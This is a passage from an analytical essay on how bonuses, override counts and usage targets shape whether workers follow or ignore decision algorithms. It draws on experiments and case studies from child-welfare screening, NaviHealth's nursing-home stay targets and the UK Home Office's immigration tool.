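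The same reasoning applies to a bonus for independent judgement. When an employer pays for one thing, everything else becomes relatively less worthwhile for workers. One remedy is to tie smaller rewards to the measure.

### An experiment with bonuses

Holstein and colleagues tested their bonus on 180 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. The screen showed the photograph, an algorithm's answer and the algorithm's confidence, in one of four bands. Participants could accept the answer or classify the image themselves. If they chose to classify it, they saw a grid of the 16 categories, and the algorithm's answer no longer appeared.

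The researchers picked the images so that the algorithm would do better than people on ten, people would do better on another ten, and the two would do about equally well on the rest. They expected the algorithm and people each to be right about half the time overall. They randomly assigned 60 participants to each of three payment schemes. Everyone received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more. The targeted bonus applied only to the half of the images on which the algorithm's confidence was below 50 percent.

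| | No bonus | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for any correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Extra pay for solving an image correctly | None | 3p | 6p on low-confidence images |
| Average number of images finished | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Accuracy | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Reliance | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Chose to solve, then gave the algorithm's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

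Reliance here means the share of images on which a participant accepted the algorithm's answer instead of choosing to solve the image. Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance but barely changed accuracy. The drop in reliance is large enough to take seriously with 60 people in a group.

The fixed bonus paid people for pressing the "solve" button, whether or not they worked out the answer themselves. A participant could read the algorithm's answer, press the button, pick the same answer from the grid and collect 3p extra if it was right. Some wrote afterwards that they had done this for the money. The last row of the table overstates how common this was, because it also counts people who looked at the image and agreed with the algorithm. Even so, much of the fall in reliance may have been a change in which button people pressed.

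Results for the three kinds of image support this reading:

| Images | Accuracy: none, fixed, targeted | Reliance: none, fixed, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| People and algorithm about equal | 0.613, 0.601, 0.599 | 0.485, 0.177, 0.324 |
| Algorithm better | 0.814, 0.841, 0.871 | 0.734, 0.297, 0.523 |
| People better | 0.499, 0.482, 0.573 | 0.221, 0.154, 0.131 |

On the images where the algorithm was better, participants with the fixed bonus accepted its answer far less often but were right slightly more often. If the algorithm was right on all ten of these images, as the selection method suggests, the answers that people gave as their own were right about 30 percent of the time without a bonus and about 77 percent with the fixed one. An extra 3p is unlikely to have made people that much better at judging the images, so most of the answers that participants with the fixed bonus gave as their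 own probably came from people who copied the algorithm or had already agreed with it.

The size of the fixed bonus may have encouraged this. The researchers set it so that someone who solved every image would earn about as much as someone who always accepted, assuming that an image takes 20 seconds to solve. Participants with the fixed bonus finished almost 27 images in 300 seconds, or about 11 seconds each, even though they chose to solve most of them. Solving took much less time than assumed, so the bonus overpaid for it.

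The targeted bonus looks better. On the images where people did better than the algorithm, and where independent judgement is therefore most useful, accuracy was 0.573, compared with 0.499 without a bonus. But people with the targeted bonus also accepted the algorithm's answer less often on the images where the algorithm did better than people. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the scheme worked by directing effort to the right images, because its accuracy gain was statistically significant on images that carried a bonus and not on the others. However, the two gains were similar, at 1.3 and 1.0 percentage points.

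The experiment gives good evidence that payment changes which option people choose, but weak evidence that it improves their decisions. The paper reports the overall differences in accuracy as highly significant, but by its own figures they are only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people in each group, a difference of that size would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5. Researchers usually look for about 2, and the paper reports 5 for one comparison and 6 for the other, possibly because of the unusual way it weights participants. The gain on the images where people did better is larger, at a quarter of a standard deviation, but 60 people per group are too few to establish that gain either.

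Participants offered the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load than those without a bonus. They finished fewer images on average, although this difference could be due to chance. Multiplying the number of images finished by accuracy gives roughly 16.3 correct images per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the fixed bonus and 15.4 with the targeted bonus. An office that has to handle every call by the end of the shift might not consider the targeted bonus an improvement.

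### From paid online tasks to salaried work

Screening calls to a child-abuse hotline differs from this experiment in almost every respect that matters to the model. The image task needed no training, wrong answers harmed nobody, and effort meant a few seconds against a countdown clock. A screener's effort may mean a difficult phone call or an hour with old case files. Her rewards include her standing with colleagues, her chances of promotion and her concern for the child, and her salary is usually the same whichever way she decides. Holstein and colleagues say that their payments do not capture such motives, and that a bonus scheme would be harder to introduce where staff earn fixed salaries.

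It also matters that participants in the experiment saw the algorithm's answer together with the image. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of how people use advice from language models, warns that this arrangement can produce artificially high over-reliance because people have less reason to engage with the question. In that study, participants had to answer before they saw any advice. A screener in Allegheny County has already spoken to the caller and checked the details by the time she runs the tool, so she may rely on it less to begin with than participants who saw everything at once. A bonus would then have less over-reliance to correct.

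Research on payment in such studies doesn't establish how far their results apply elsewhere. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with algorithmic help. Of these, 52 used bonuses, but researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts, and only 12 studies discussed how the payment might have affected the results. Among the few that deliberately varied payment, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to people's trust in a model. The studies used different tasks and measures, so their findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

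Kaur and colleagues left out studies that used only employees or students, and they considered only monetary incentives. An agency therefore can't learn from their review whether its screeners would respond to a measure as online workers respond to a bonus. The response could be weaker, because a professional may refuse to change a decision about a child to get a better grade. It could also be stronger, because a screener may work under the same measure for years, hear from colleagues how to satisfy it and worry about its effect on her reputation. A study participant has only five minutes to find the loophole in a payment scheme and no reason to care about it afterwards.

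The direction of the effects probably carries over better than their size. People other than online workers can also be expected to check less when checking costs more, and to hesitate to disagree when disagreement gets them into trouble. But an agency that scaled up the 3p and 6p bonuses would be guessing at how large the effect would be.

Kaur and colleagues consider paying participants extra for being right when the algorithm is wrong, but decide against it because their study aims to observe how people naturally rely on advice. The idea might suit an agency better, since an agency wants to change how its staff rely on the algorithm. The agency would still have to establish when the algorithm was wrong, and the algorithm's own proxy would reveal only some of the errors. Holstein and colleagues recommend giving workers a say in which trade-offs between accuracy, mental load and pay are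 acceptable, but in their own experiment the researchers set all three schemes themselves.

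## Measures that push workers to follow the algorithm

Workers who override an algorithm may have to fill in a form, answer awkward questions from a manager or, at worst, lose their job. Organisations discourage overrides by counting disagreements, setting targets for how closely staff must match predictions, or making it quicker to agree with the algorithm.

### Override rates at the Allegheny hotline

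Staff at Allegheny County's hotline told Kawakami and colleagues that an internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode mandatory screen-ins, the high-risk reports that the software marks for investigation. Some had attended these meetings and others had only heard about them. None of them knew whether the team had an acceptable rate in mind, but they believed they had exceeded an unspoken limit in some months. One supervisor said that when screeners asked whether they really had to assign a report with a high score and no safety concerns, she walked them through the decision because "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

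The pressure may have been worse because the county did not state an expected override rate. If it had said it expected supervisors to override a quarter of these reports, a supervisor well below that rate would have had little to fear from one more override. Without a stated rate, any override could have attracted attention.

Staff said the team counted the high-risk reports that supervisors closed, but nobody mentioned a similar count of the low-scoring families that supervisors investigated. A supervisor who worried about her numbers could therefore improve them only by sending more families for investigation.

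Supervisors also had to give written reasons when they overrode a mandatory screen-in, but not when they accepted it. The tool's designers wanted this step to make supervisors slow down and reflect, and also hoped to collect feedback on scores that might be wrong. Staff found it tedious and doubted that anyone used what they wrote. They often heard nothing back, and the replies they did get tended to explain why the score was right. Some staff found these replies dismissive or even hostile, and some stopped sending feedback. When that happens, the county receives fewer reports of bad scores whether or not the scores have improved.

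Some staff told the researchers that they sometimes agreed with the tool against their own judgement, and the researchers observed a similar case themselves. A screener who said the score had never changed her recommendation decided to close a report, then saw a high score and recommended an investigation instead. "I have to recommend it," she explained, although the score was below the mandatory range. This is only one decision, but the researchers saw it directly and didn't have to rely on anyone's memory. It suggests that the pressure extended to cases where the county had no rule.

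Such decisions burden families, who go through investigations that the screener thought unnecessary, and caseworkers, who have to carry them out. One supervisor said caseworkers had complained to her about reports she had sent on because of pressure from above. She found it hard to explain these decisions to them because caseworkers don't see the score. Caseworkers pressed her to send on fewer reports, and she closed one with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work.

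This evidence comes from 13 people's accounts of what they thought their managers wanted, so it doesn't establish what the analytics team intended or whether anyone suffered for overriding too often. Some screeners insisted that the score never influenced them. In early research, supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins, which suggests that overriding was permitted. Staff did believe that they disagreed with the tool less than they used to. They attributed this partly to getting used to it and partly to giving up on changing it.

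The county's managers had reason to watch overrides. In a 2018 interview that Kawakami and colleagues quote, a deputy director said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, not on a child's risk a year or two later, and that getting them to trust a score was "a process". If screeners ignore a useful score out of habit, managers can't address the problem until someone notices it. But a screener who thinks that long-term risk isn't hers to judge may keep making decisions that disagree with the score, however much she trusts the prediction.

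### A 1 percent target for rehabilitation stays

NaviHealth, an American company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital, gave its staff an explicit numerical target. Its clients are insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private, taxpayer-funded alternative to Medicare, the public health insurance that mostly covers older Americans. UnitedHealth Group, the largest of these insurers, bought NaviHealth in 2020. Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, investigated the company using internal documents and interviews with former employees.

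NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how many days a patient will need in a nursing home by comparing her diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of 6 million earlier patients. A case manager, often a trained therapist, runs the algorithm and gathers the medical records. As the predicted discharge date approaches, the manager either asks for more time or recommends that the insurer stop paying. One of the company's physicians makes the final decision.

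According to the documents, NaviHealth expected case managers in 2022 to keep their patients' stays within 3 percent of the days the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it tightened the target to less than 1 percent. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the algorithm allotted ten patients 100 days, their combined stays could be no more than 101 days.

This leaves little room for a patient who recovers slowly. One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients, and had recently had 40. The algorithm gave one of them, a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, 17 days. If it gave every patient 17 days, the case manager would have this much leeway:

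| Patients | Predicted days in total | Extra days allowed at 3% | Extra days allowed at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 170 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 27 | 459 | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 40 | 680 | 20.4 | 6.8 |

A group representing nursing homes told a Senate inquiry about a patient for whom the algorithm predicted a stay of 13.2 days, although a doctor had prescribed intravenous medicine for 16 days beyond that. The insurer did not pay for the extra days. If it had, those 16 days would have used up a case manager's 1 percent allowance for about 94 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each. Under the 3 percent target, they would have used up the allowance for about 31 such patients.

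Early departures could offset long stays, because the 2023 target included "short stays", in which a patient either chose to recover at home or soon went back to hospital. On that reading, a patient who became seriously ill and returned to hospital five days into a predicted 17-day stay would have improved the case manager's figures by 12 days.

Managers could see each case manager's performance. A presentation that NaviHealth shared with a group of employees showed case managers' monthly results against the target, how many patients they handled per day, and how many they saw in person. Former employees said that supervisors questioned case managers who exceeded the target, and that missing it could lead to discipline or dismissal even if Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including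 the one on length of stay. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload.

The former case managers said the company denied most of the requests for more time that they dared to make. Lynch recalled a 78-year-old man who couldn't yet climb the stairs in his home after knee surgery. She thought Medicare's rules probably did not support a longer stay, but she was uncomfortable when her manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down the stairs on his bottom. The director of rehabilitation told her that wasn't safe.

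Staff had another reason not to ask. In 2021, before the documented targets, NaviHealth employees in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were ending payment for patients the employees had clearly marked as not ready to leave. A supervisor replied that one reviewer wasn't necessarily reading everything the employees wrote. A case manager in that position has little hope of helping the patient by disagreeing with the algorithm, so even a small risk may lead her to stop disagreeing.

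UnitedHealth said it was false that NaviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. It said that medical directors make these decisions using Medicare's criteria. A NaviHealth spokesperson said that the 1 percent target was one of several performance measures, that the company did not apply it to individual patients, and that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if someone missed it. The spokesperson did not deny that the target existed. The dispute is about how managers used it, and the evidence comes from a few former employees, most of them anonymous, whose accounts don't show how many stays the target shortened.

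The estate of the patient Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs filed a class action against UnitedHealth in November 2023 over its use of the algorithm, and the company says the suit is unjustified, according to the encyclopedia entry *nH Predict*. Medicare's regulators had already told insurers that from 2024 they must base such decisions on the individual patient's circumstances and could not rely on an algorithm that doesn't account for them.

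NaviHealth had a real problem to solve. For decades, some nursing homes made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and many patients would rather be at home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found the algorithm useful for understanding a patient's likely needs and objected only to how the company applied it. But the target doesn't distinguish a day of intravenous antibiotics from a day the nursing home added to its bill for no reason.

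A target like this also makes it harder to find out whether the algorithm works. If case managers get patients out on the predicted date, the predictions will look accurate in the records, even if the patients weren't ready to leave. If NaviHealth then adds those stays to its database, later predictions will be based partly on them. The company says the database includes other Medicare Advantage patients but declined to give its exact sources.

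Length of stay was already a doubtful proxy for need. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told STAT that how long patients stay also depends on things like family support and what they can afford. When patients leave early because they can't pay, an algorithm trained on their records will predict shorter stays for others like them.

### A written reason for rejecting but not for accepting

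An organisation can favour the algorithm without setting a target. The UK Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which immigration cases staff should act on next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some of the training material through freedom of information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

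How much this matters depends on the volume of work. Suppose an official looks at 60 recommendations a day and thinks 20 of them are wrong. If explaining each rejection takes three minutes, rejecting all 20 takes an hour that she could spend on the backlog. She may reject only the worst ones and let the doubtful ones through. The effect of the different time limits is harder to predict. They make it easier to undo a rejection than an acceptance, but an official might reject more readily if she knows she can change her mind.

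The Information Commissioner's Office's *Decision notice* (2024) records what the Home Office told the UK information regulator during a dispute over what it had to disclose. The Home Office said that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations and encourages staff to reject those they consider inappropriate. Accepting a recommendation doesn't trigger any action until a member of staff enters it in another system. These are significant differences from NaviHealth. If this account is right, a Home Office official who rejects many recommendations has more to write but isn't held to a target.

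Privacy International says that the training material mentions recommendations about deportations and bail conditions. The Home Office says that IPIC only helps to decide which case a caseworker should take up next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. The regulator accepted this explanation and let the Home Office withhold the rest of the material, but its ruling was about freedom of information. It did not assess whether the software leads officials to accept its recommendations too readily. In August 2025, Privacy International filed a separate complaint, *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, about the Home Office's use of personal data in IPIC and another tool.

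None of this evidence includes officials' actual decisions. Requiring reasons only for rejections makes rejecting a recommendation take more effort, but the effect in the Home Office remains unknown without acceptance rates from before and after such a rule, or interviews with the people who work under it. The rule may also have some benefit, because an explanation of why a recommendation was wrong could help the Home Office correct the software, if someone reads it. The Home Office could get the same information with less of a push towards acceptance if it also asked for a short reason for some accepted recommendations.

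### Why managers might want more agreement

The evidence so far has mostly concerned workers who had good reasons to disagree with the algorithm. A manager could reply that many workers have no such reasons, and that a tool that predicts better than they do is wasted if they ignore it. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) offers some support for this view from child-protection screening in a large county in the western United States.

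The county's screening teams meet for an hour in the morning or afternoon to discuss up to four reports. Each team has a facilitator and up to three caseworkers. In December 2021 the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 that, like Allegheny's, predicts whether a child will be removed from home within two years. It draws on 460 items of data, mostly about the household's history with child-protection agencies, and uses nothing from the current report. Because of a technical limitation, the county could display the score only in the morning sessions. Managers told facilitators to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise deliberate as before. The county is therefore an example of how far people follow a score when nobody pushes them to.

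Haim and Vaithianathan analyzed about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, with one record for each child in each report. They conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to take up low-risk reports. It also moved some of the reports they did take up from formal investigation to a less intrusive assessment. The effects were small and faded over time, even though staff consulted the score more often. Staff may have learned from the score already, or they may have begun to look at it without acting on it. The score may also have become less accurate.

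After the county introduced the score, morning teams took up 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, even though the average risk score was the same. This comparison can't show how much of the gap came from the tool, because the researchers had no reliable record of which earlier reports went to which session and so couldn't tell how the sessions differed beforehand. The paper describes its method as a before-and-after comparison of mornings and afternoons, but its limitations section says that unreliable timestamps made such a comparison impossible.

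The results are also inconsistent. One passage attributes the overall effect to teams taking up more low-risk reports, while the abstract and conclusions report that they took up fewer. In the paper's most detailed estimate, the probability that a team would take up a very low-risk report fell by 3.7 percentage points when the score was available, though this could be due to chance. The same estimate implies a rise of about 5 points for high-risk reports, although according to the abstract the effects did not extend to them. The study is reasonable evidence that the score did not transform screening, but it leaves uncertain which decisions the score changed.

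The county's screen showed the score as a colour as well as a number, and Haim and Vaithianathan compared reports just above and just below the points where the colour changed. Most colour changes made no difference. But teams were more likely to take up a report and to order a formal investigation if it was just inside red rather than just inside orange, even though the predicted risk was almost the same. At the boundary between very low and low risk, teams unexpectedly took up fewer of the reports in the higher category. If the result for red is reliable, a label can influence staff even when no rule tells them how to respond to it.

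The argument for pushing workers harder to follow the score is that, in this county, it predicted removals within two years much better than the teams' decisions did. Haim and Vaithianathan describe a dilemma for agencies, which can either leave staff free to ignore a tool, in which case it may change very little, or enforce it through a policy or rule. They suggest that an agency could take up every high-risk report by default, unless the team overrides the default and gives its reasons. Allegheny County already does something close to this, although the paper does not test it.

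As in Allegheny County, a better prediction of removals doesn't mean the teams made worse decisions. Their legal task was to consider whether a child was in imminent danger, and some of their decisions may have prevented a removal. One of the researchers, Rhema Vaithianathan, also helped develop the Allegheny tool, and so has a professional interest in such scores being useful.

A randomised field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, cited by Haim and Vaithianathan, gives managers a better reason for optimism. A similar tool led to more accurate interventions, fewer injuries recorded by hospitals, and smaller racial and economic disparities. If that result holds elsewhere, a worker who refuses to look at a score could be depriving children of protection. But as Haim and Vaithianathan describe it, the experiment tested the introduction of a tool, so it doesn't show that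 penalising staff for overriding the tool would make children safer still.

A manager who wants fewer overrides would also discourage some that the agency should want. Kawakami and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the Allegheny hotline's records, by Maria De-Arteaga and others, which found that staff could reliably detect and override erroneous scores. Their own observations suggest how staff do this. In one case, staff overrode a high score that seemed to reflect the record of a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, they investigated a family despite its low score because the caller was worried about a visiting relative whom the score did not account for.

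### Counting overrides and checking them

A count of overrides can't distinguish these decisions from bad ones, just as it couldn't distinguish worker B from worker C in the earlier example. NaviHealth's target has the same weakness. Suppose two case managers each go 20 days over the predicted total. One kept a patient in the nursing home for antibiotics that Medicare covers, while the other forgot to arrange equipment that a patient needed at home. A manager could tell the two cases apart only by reading the files.

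Checking whether a decision was right takes more work than keeping a count. At NaviHealth, someone would have to decide whether each patient still met Medicare's criteria on the extra days. At the Allegheny hotline, experienced colleagues could reread the reports that supervisors closed, as Pennsylvania's Department of Aging once did with rejected reports about older adults.

The count can still help managers decide where to look. If the override rate at a hotline suddenly doubles, the software may have developed a fault or new staff may have misunderstood it. NaviHealth's spokesperson similarly described the 1 percent target as a prompt for supervisors to look into the reasons. But former employees said that when a patient stayed too long, supervisors wanted to know what the case manager could have done differently to get the patient out on time, and would not accept that the patient simply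 needed more care. The replies that Allegheny's staff described also tended to start from the assumption that the score was right. If managers investigating an override can't conclude that the algorithm was wrong, workers have good reason to treat the count as a target, whatever managers call it.

Reviewing only overrides would catch workers who wrongly rejected a recommendation but miss those who wrongly accepted one, so a worker could escape criticism by accepting everything. The annual checks that the Home Office describes would not catch wrong acceptances either, because they sample the software's data and rules rather than officials' decisions. An agency that can reread only ten decisions a week would learn more from five overrides and five acceptances than from ten overrides. It would also have to tell a worker when reviewers decide she was right.

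## Measures that lead workers to avoid the algorithm or only appear to use it

Staff at the Allegheny hotline worried about being seen to disagree with their tool. Other workers may worry about being seen to agree with one, because a manager might question the need for an employee who only repeats the software's recommendations. That fear gives them a reason to override an algorithm even when they believe it is right. If their employer counts how often they use the tool, or uses its output to set how much someone gets paid, they may use it constantly without it affecting their decisions.

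### Overriding to look skilled

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models why a worker might avoid the algorithm. She has to predict which of two outcomes will occur, and both she and her manager can see the algorithm's prediction. She is either high-skilled (more accurate than the algorithm) or low-skilled (less accurate). She knows which she is, but her manager initially thinks the two are equally likely. He revises his opinion of her once the outcome is known, and she cares only about that opinion.

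When workers disagree with the algorithm, the employer wants low-skilled workers to follow it and high-skilled workers to trust themselves. This arrangement can't last, because if only high-skilled workers ever overrode the algorithm, the manager could infer from a single override that a worker was skilled, even if her prediction turned out wrong. Low-skilled workers would then start overriding too. But if they overrode the algorithm every time they disagreed with it, the manager would learn nothing from the override itself and could judge workers only by their accuracy. A low-skilled worker would then look better if she followed the algorithm. Weitzner shows that low-skilled workers end up overriding some of the time.

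Let v_L be the accuracy of a low-skilled worker on her own, v_H that of a high-skilled worker, and α that of the algorithm. Let γ be the probability that a low-skilled worker follows the algorithm when they disagree. The average accuracy of the two kinds of worker is then:

½ × [v_H + γ × α + (1 − γ) × v_L]

The first column of figures below is Weitzner's own example. The second comes from solving the same equations with larger differences in accuracy.

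| | Weitzner's example | Larger differences |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skilled worker alone | 55% | 60% |
| Algorithm alone | 60% | 80% |
| High-skilled worker alone | 62% | 90% |
| How often low-skilled workers follow the algorithm when they disagree with it | 1.5% | 45% |
| Average accuracy of workers who have the algorithm | 58.5% | 79.5% |
| Average accuracy if low-skilled workers always followed it | 61% | 85% |

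In both examples, the employer would get better predictions from the algorithm alone than from its workers, even though half of the workers predict better than the algorithm. In the first example, the algorithm is barely better than the low-skilled workers, so they lose little accuracy by ignoring it, and they almost always do. They follow the algorithm more often when it is more accurate.

Weitzner considers several remedies. The manager could ask workers for their own predictions and make the final decision himself, but low-skilled workers would still have a reason to report something different from the algorithm's prediction. The employer could show that prediction only to the worker, so that nobody could tell when she had copied it. This would work in Weitzner's model, but the people who maintain the software will want to see its output, and a manager who has promised not to look may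 be tempted to. A secure long-term wage that doesn't depend on performance would also remove the problem, but Weitzner thinks such contracts are unrealistic, partly because they might attract mostly low-skilled applicants.

The model suits important decisions that a worker makes only occasionally, such as forecasting a company's cash flow. It fits frequent decisions less well, because a manager who sees hundreds of results soon learns who is good. Screening calls to a child-abuse hotline falls in between. Screeners make many decisions, but their supervisors seldom find out which were right, so a screener's reputation may depend heavily on how she appears to decide.

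The evidence Weitzner cites is suggestive at best. In one study, patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. In another, 90 percent of judges did worse than a bail algorithm when they overrode it. They may have wanted to look independent or, as Weitzner acknowledges, they may have made mistakes.

### An experiment on being seen to rely

To separate concern about appearances from ordinary mistakes, a researcher has to change only who can see a worker's reliance on the algorithm. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, did this in July 2025 with 450 freelancers in the United States, one of whom later withdrew their data. He hired them through Upwork, an online marketplace where many already did similar work, and paid each $10 for a job of about half an hour.

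Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle". She chose an answer before seeing the algorithm's, and could switch if the two differed. Almog told workers that the algorithm was right 85 percent of the time. He also told them that a human resources specialist would score their work and that 30 percent of the workers would be offered the same job again at double the pay.

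A third of the workers learned that the specialist would see only their final accuracy. The rest learned that she would also see how often they had switched to the algorithm's answer. All of them knew she had been told to favour whoever was likely to be most accurate in another session of the same task, with the same help from the algorithm.

| | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance |
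|---|---|---|
| Switched to the algorithm's answer, share of all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, share of images where the two disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the algorithm's 85% | 24.7% | 18.5% |

The differences in switching and in final accuracy are both statistically significant. Workers whose reliance was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were not measurably better. They also did not get better at spotting the algorithm's mistakes. Almog took the answers of workers whose reliance was private and reversed a random 14 percent of their switches, which lowered their reliance to the other group's level. After this change, the algorithm's advice improved their accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 20.3 points for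 workers whose reliance was visible. The visible group's extra overrides therefore reduced accuracy about as much as random overrides would have.

Almog's paper includes a simple model of the choice. Let p be a worker's confidence in her first answer and κ the algorithm's accuracy. If she is judged only on accuracy, she should switch whenever p is at most κ. Now suppose she expects the evaluator to take off λ points of accuracy for each extra point of reliance. She then switches only if:

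p ≤ κ − λ

Almog later asked 93 of the workers who returned for the second job to score other workers' results, and these scores give a rough estimate of λ. The scorers' pay depended partly on how accurate their chosen partner would be. On a scale of 0 to 100, they added about 1 point for each percentage point of accuracy and subtracted 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance. A worker who expected to be scored this way would set λ at 0.36 and keep any answer she was more than 49 percent sure of, even though the algorithm was right 85 percent of the time.

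The penalty might have made sense if workers who had switched often tended to do worse on the second job than others with the same accuracy. That seems unlikely to explain much of the penalty, because the second job came with the same algorithm, which was more accurate than any of these workers had been on their own.

### Why reassurance didn't help

The workers relied less on the algorithm even though they knew that the evaluator would see their accuracy and had been told to consider only that. Almog tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance was visible by telling them the evaluator knew that all the candidates had passed careful screening and had good records on Upwork. He expected this to reduce the effect, but these workers switched 4.6 points less often than the private group, while those without the reassurance switched 4.0 points less often. The difference between these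 two effects could easily be due to chance. Some workers said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the evaluator's expectations, which they tried to meet by relying less on the algorithm.

Having been judged themselves did not make workers more lenient either. All 93 evaluators had done the first job knowing that the specialist would see their reliance. In separate analyses of each evaluator's scores, reliance had a statistically clear effect for 70 evaluators, 69 of whom penalized it.

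Workers may have thought that switching made them look unsure of themselves. Almog let each of them choose a line for their public feedback on Upwork, praising their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgement. In the private group, 11.9 percent chose confidence, compared with 25.8 percent of workers who had been told that the feedback would also show whether they relied on the algorithm more than average. But the instructions also reminded this second group that heavy reliance might concern future employers and that the line could help address that concern. So the result is better evidence of how workers would defend themselves than of how much they worried unprompted. About 30 percent of them asked for the information on reliance to be left out, and Almog eventually removed it for everyone.

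The experiment is stronger evidence than most in this field because its participants did this kind of work for pay and had a real job offer at stake. But it lasted only half an hour, and participants would never meet their evaluator. The effect might be larger in a hospital or benefits office, where the criteria for a good decision are vaguer, or smaller once colleagues know each other's abilities. It could also reverse. Allegheny's screeners thought their managers wanted them to agree with the algorithm more often, and some of them did so. Before an agency shows managers how much each worker relies on the algorithm, it needs to know how its staff think those managers will interpret that information.

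An office could withhold each worker's figures from anyone who decides on promotions and give managers only the office average. Almog suggests making individual choices less visible, though he didn't test this. But managers couldn't tell from an office average which workers need help.

### Counting how often workers use the tool

An employer who thinks that staff neglect a useful algorithm may reward its use, with a target or a line in the annual appraisal. The concern is reasonable. Almog cites studies of hiring, radiology and bail decisions in which professionals underused algorithmic recommendations. The workers in his own study did too, even when nobody could see how much they relied on the algorithm. They would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had always switched to its recommendation, almost six percentage points more often than they were.

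In his model, a reward for reliance makes λ negative. If λ is −0.10, the threshold rises from 85 to 95 percent, and a worker who is 90 percent sure of her own answer gives it up for the algorithm's, which is 85 percent likely to be right. The model predicts that any such reward will make decisions less accurate, but it assumes that workers start at the best threshold, and the participants in the experiment evidently did not. A small reward might have moved them closer to it. Almog didn't test one, so the experiment can't show at what size a reward would have become too large.

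Counting how often workers use a tool differs from rewarding them for relying on it, and the count is easier to satisfy. A nurse can meet the target by opening a recommendation for every patient, closing it a few seconds later and deciding as she would have done anyway. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, some participants copied the algorithm's answer to collect a bonus meant for independent work. Workers gaming a count of use would instead appear to consult a tool that they ignore.

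*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case at a child-welfare agency that looks after about 1,300 children. Between August 2019 and March 2020, one researcher sat in on 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff. The state required the agency to use Legal Permanency Status, a tool that tracks whether a foster child is on the way to a permanent home, with the birth parents or through adoption or guardianship. At regular meetings about each case, the team had to rate the child's current placement "Good", "Fair" or "Poor".

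The researcher attended 40 of these meetings. The team completed the tool at every one, but at 35 of them it did so towards the end, as a requirement to get through. Sixteen of the 20 interviewees were indifferent to how the agency used the tool. One supervisor said, "I let the Permanency Consultants score it however they like". The rating could also be misleading. Another staff member explained that a placement was rated "Good" as soon as the court set a hearing date, even if the child might wait three more years for a permanent home.

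Some staff did find the tool useful. Eight of the 20 said it gave them a sense of urgency about finding children a permanent home. A form that most people fill in out of duty may therefore still influence a few of them, but the record of completed forms doesn't show how many.

### Changing the inputs until the result fits

The same agency used another tool whose output determined how much foster parents were paid. Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths, or CANS, began as a questionnaire that helped professionals discuss a child's needs and plan her care. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023), a two-year study in the same child-welfare system in Wisconsin, counts 104 items in eight areas. The state later built an algorithm on the questionnaire. From the caseworker's scores, it recommends mental health services, a level of foster care from 1 to 5, and a rate of pay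 for the foster parents, which rises with the child's needs. Caseworkers complete the questionnaire within 30 days of a child's arrival or move to a new home, and then every six months.

The Allegheny County software takes most of its information from existing records, but with CANS, caseworkers supply the scores themselves, largely from what foster parents tell them. If the parents think the rate is too low, the caseworker can raise the scores until the algorithm produces a higher rate. Of the 20 people Saxena and colleagues interviewed, 18 complained that the tool left them no room for judgement, and staff described changing the scores as the only way to regain some discretion. One supervisor said that "CANS has become all about the rate".

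Staff gave Saxena and Guha several reasons for doing this. Good foster homes are scarce, and a child who keeps moving struggles to form relationships, so caseworkers try to keep foster parents from giving up. Many staff thought the basic rate was too low. Some foster parents also bargained. A supervisor described some who had received $1,500 for one child and expected the same for the next, whatever that child needed.

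The payment rule made the conflict worse because it tied foster parents' pay to the child's assessed needs. Foster parents who took a child to therapy and helped her settle could be paid less after her next assessment. A caseworker who scored the child honestly might then lose the foster home that had helped her.

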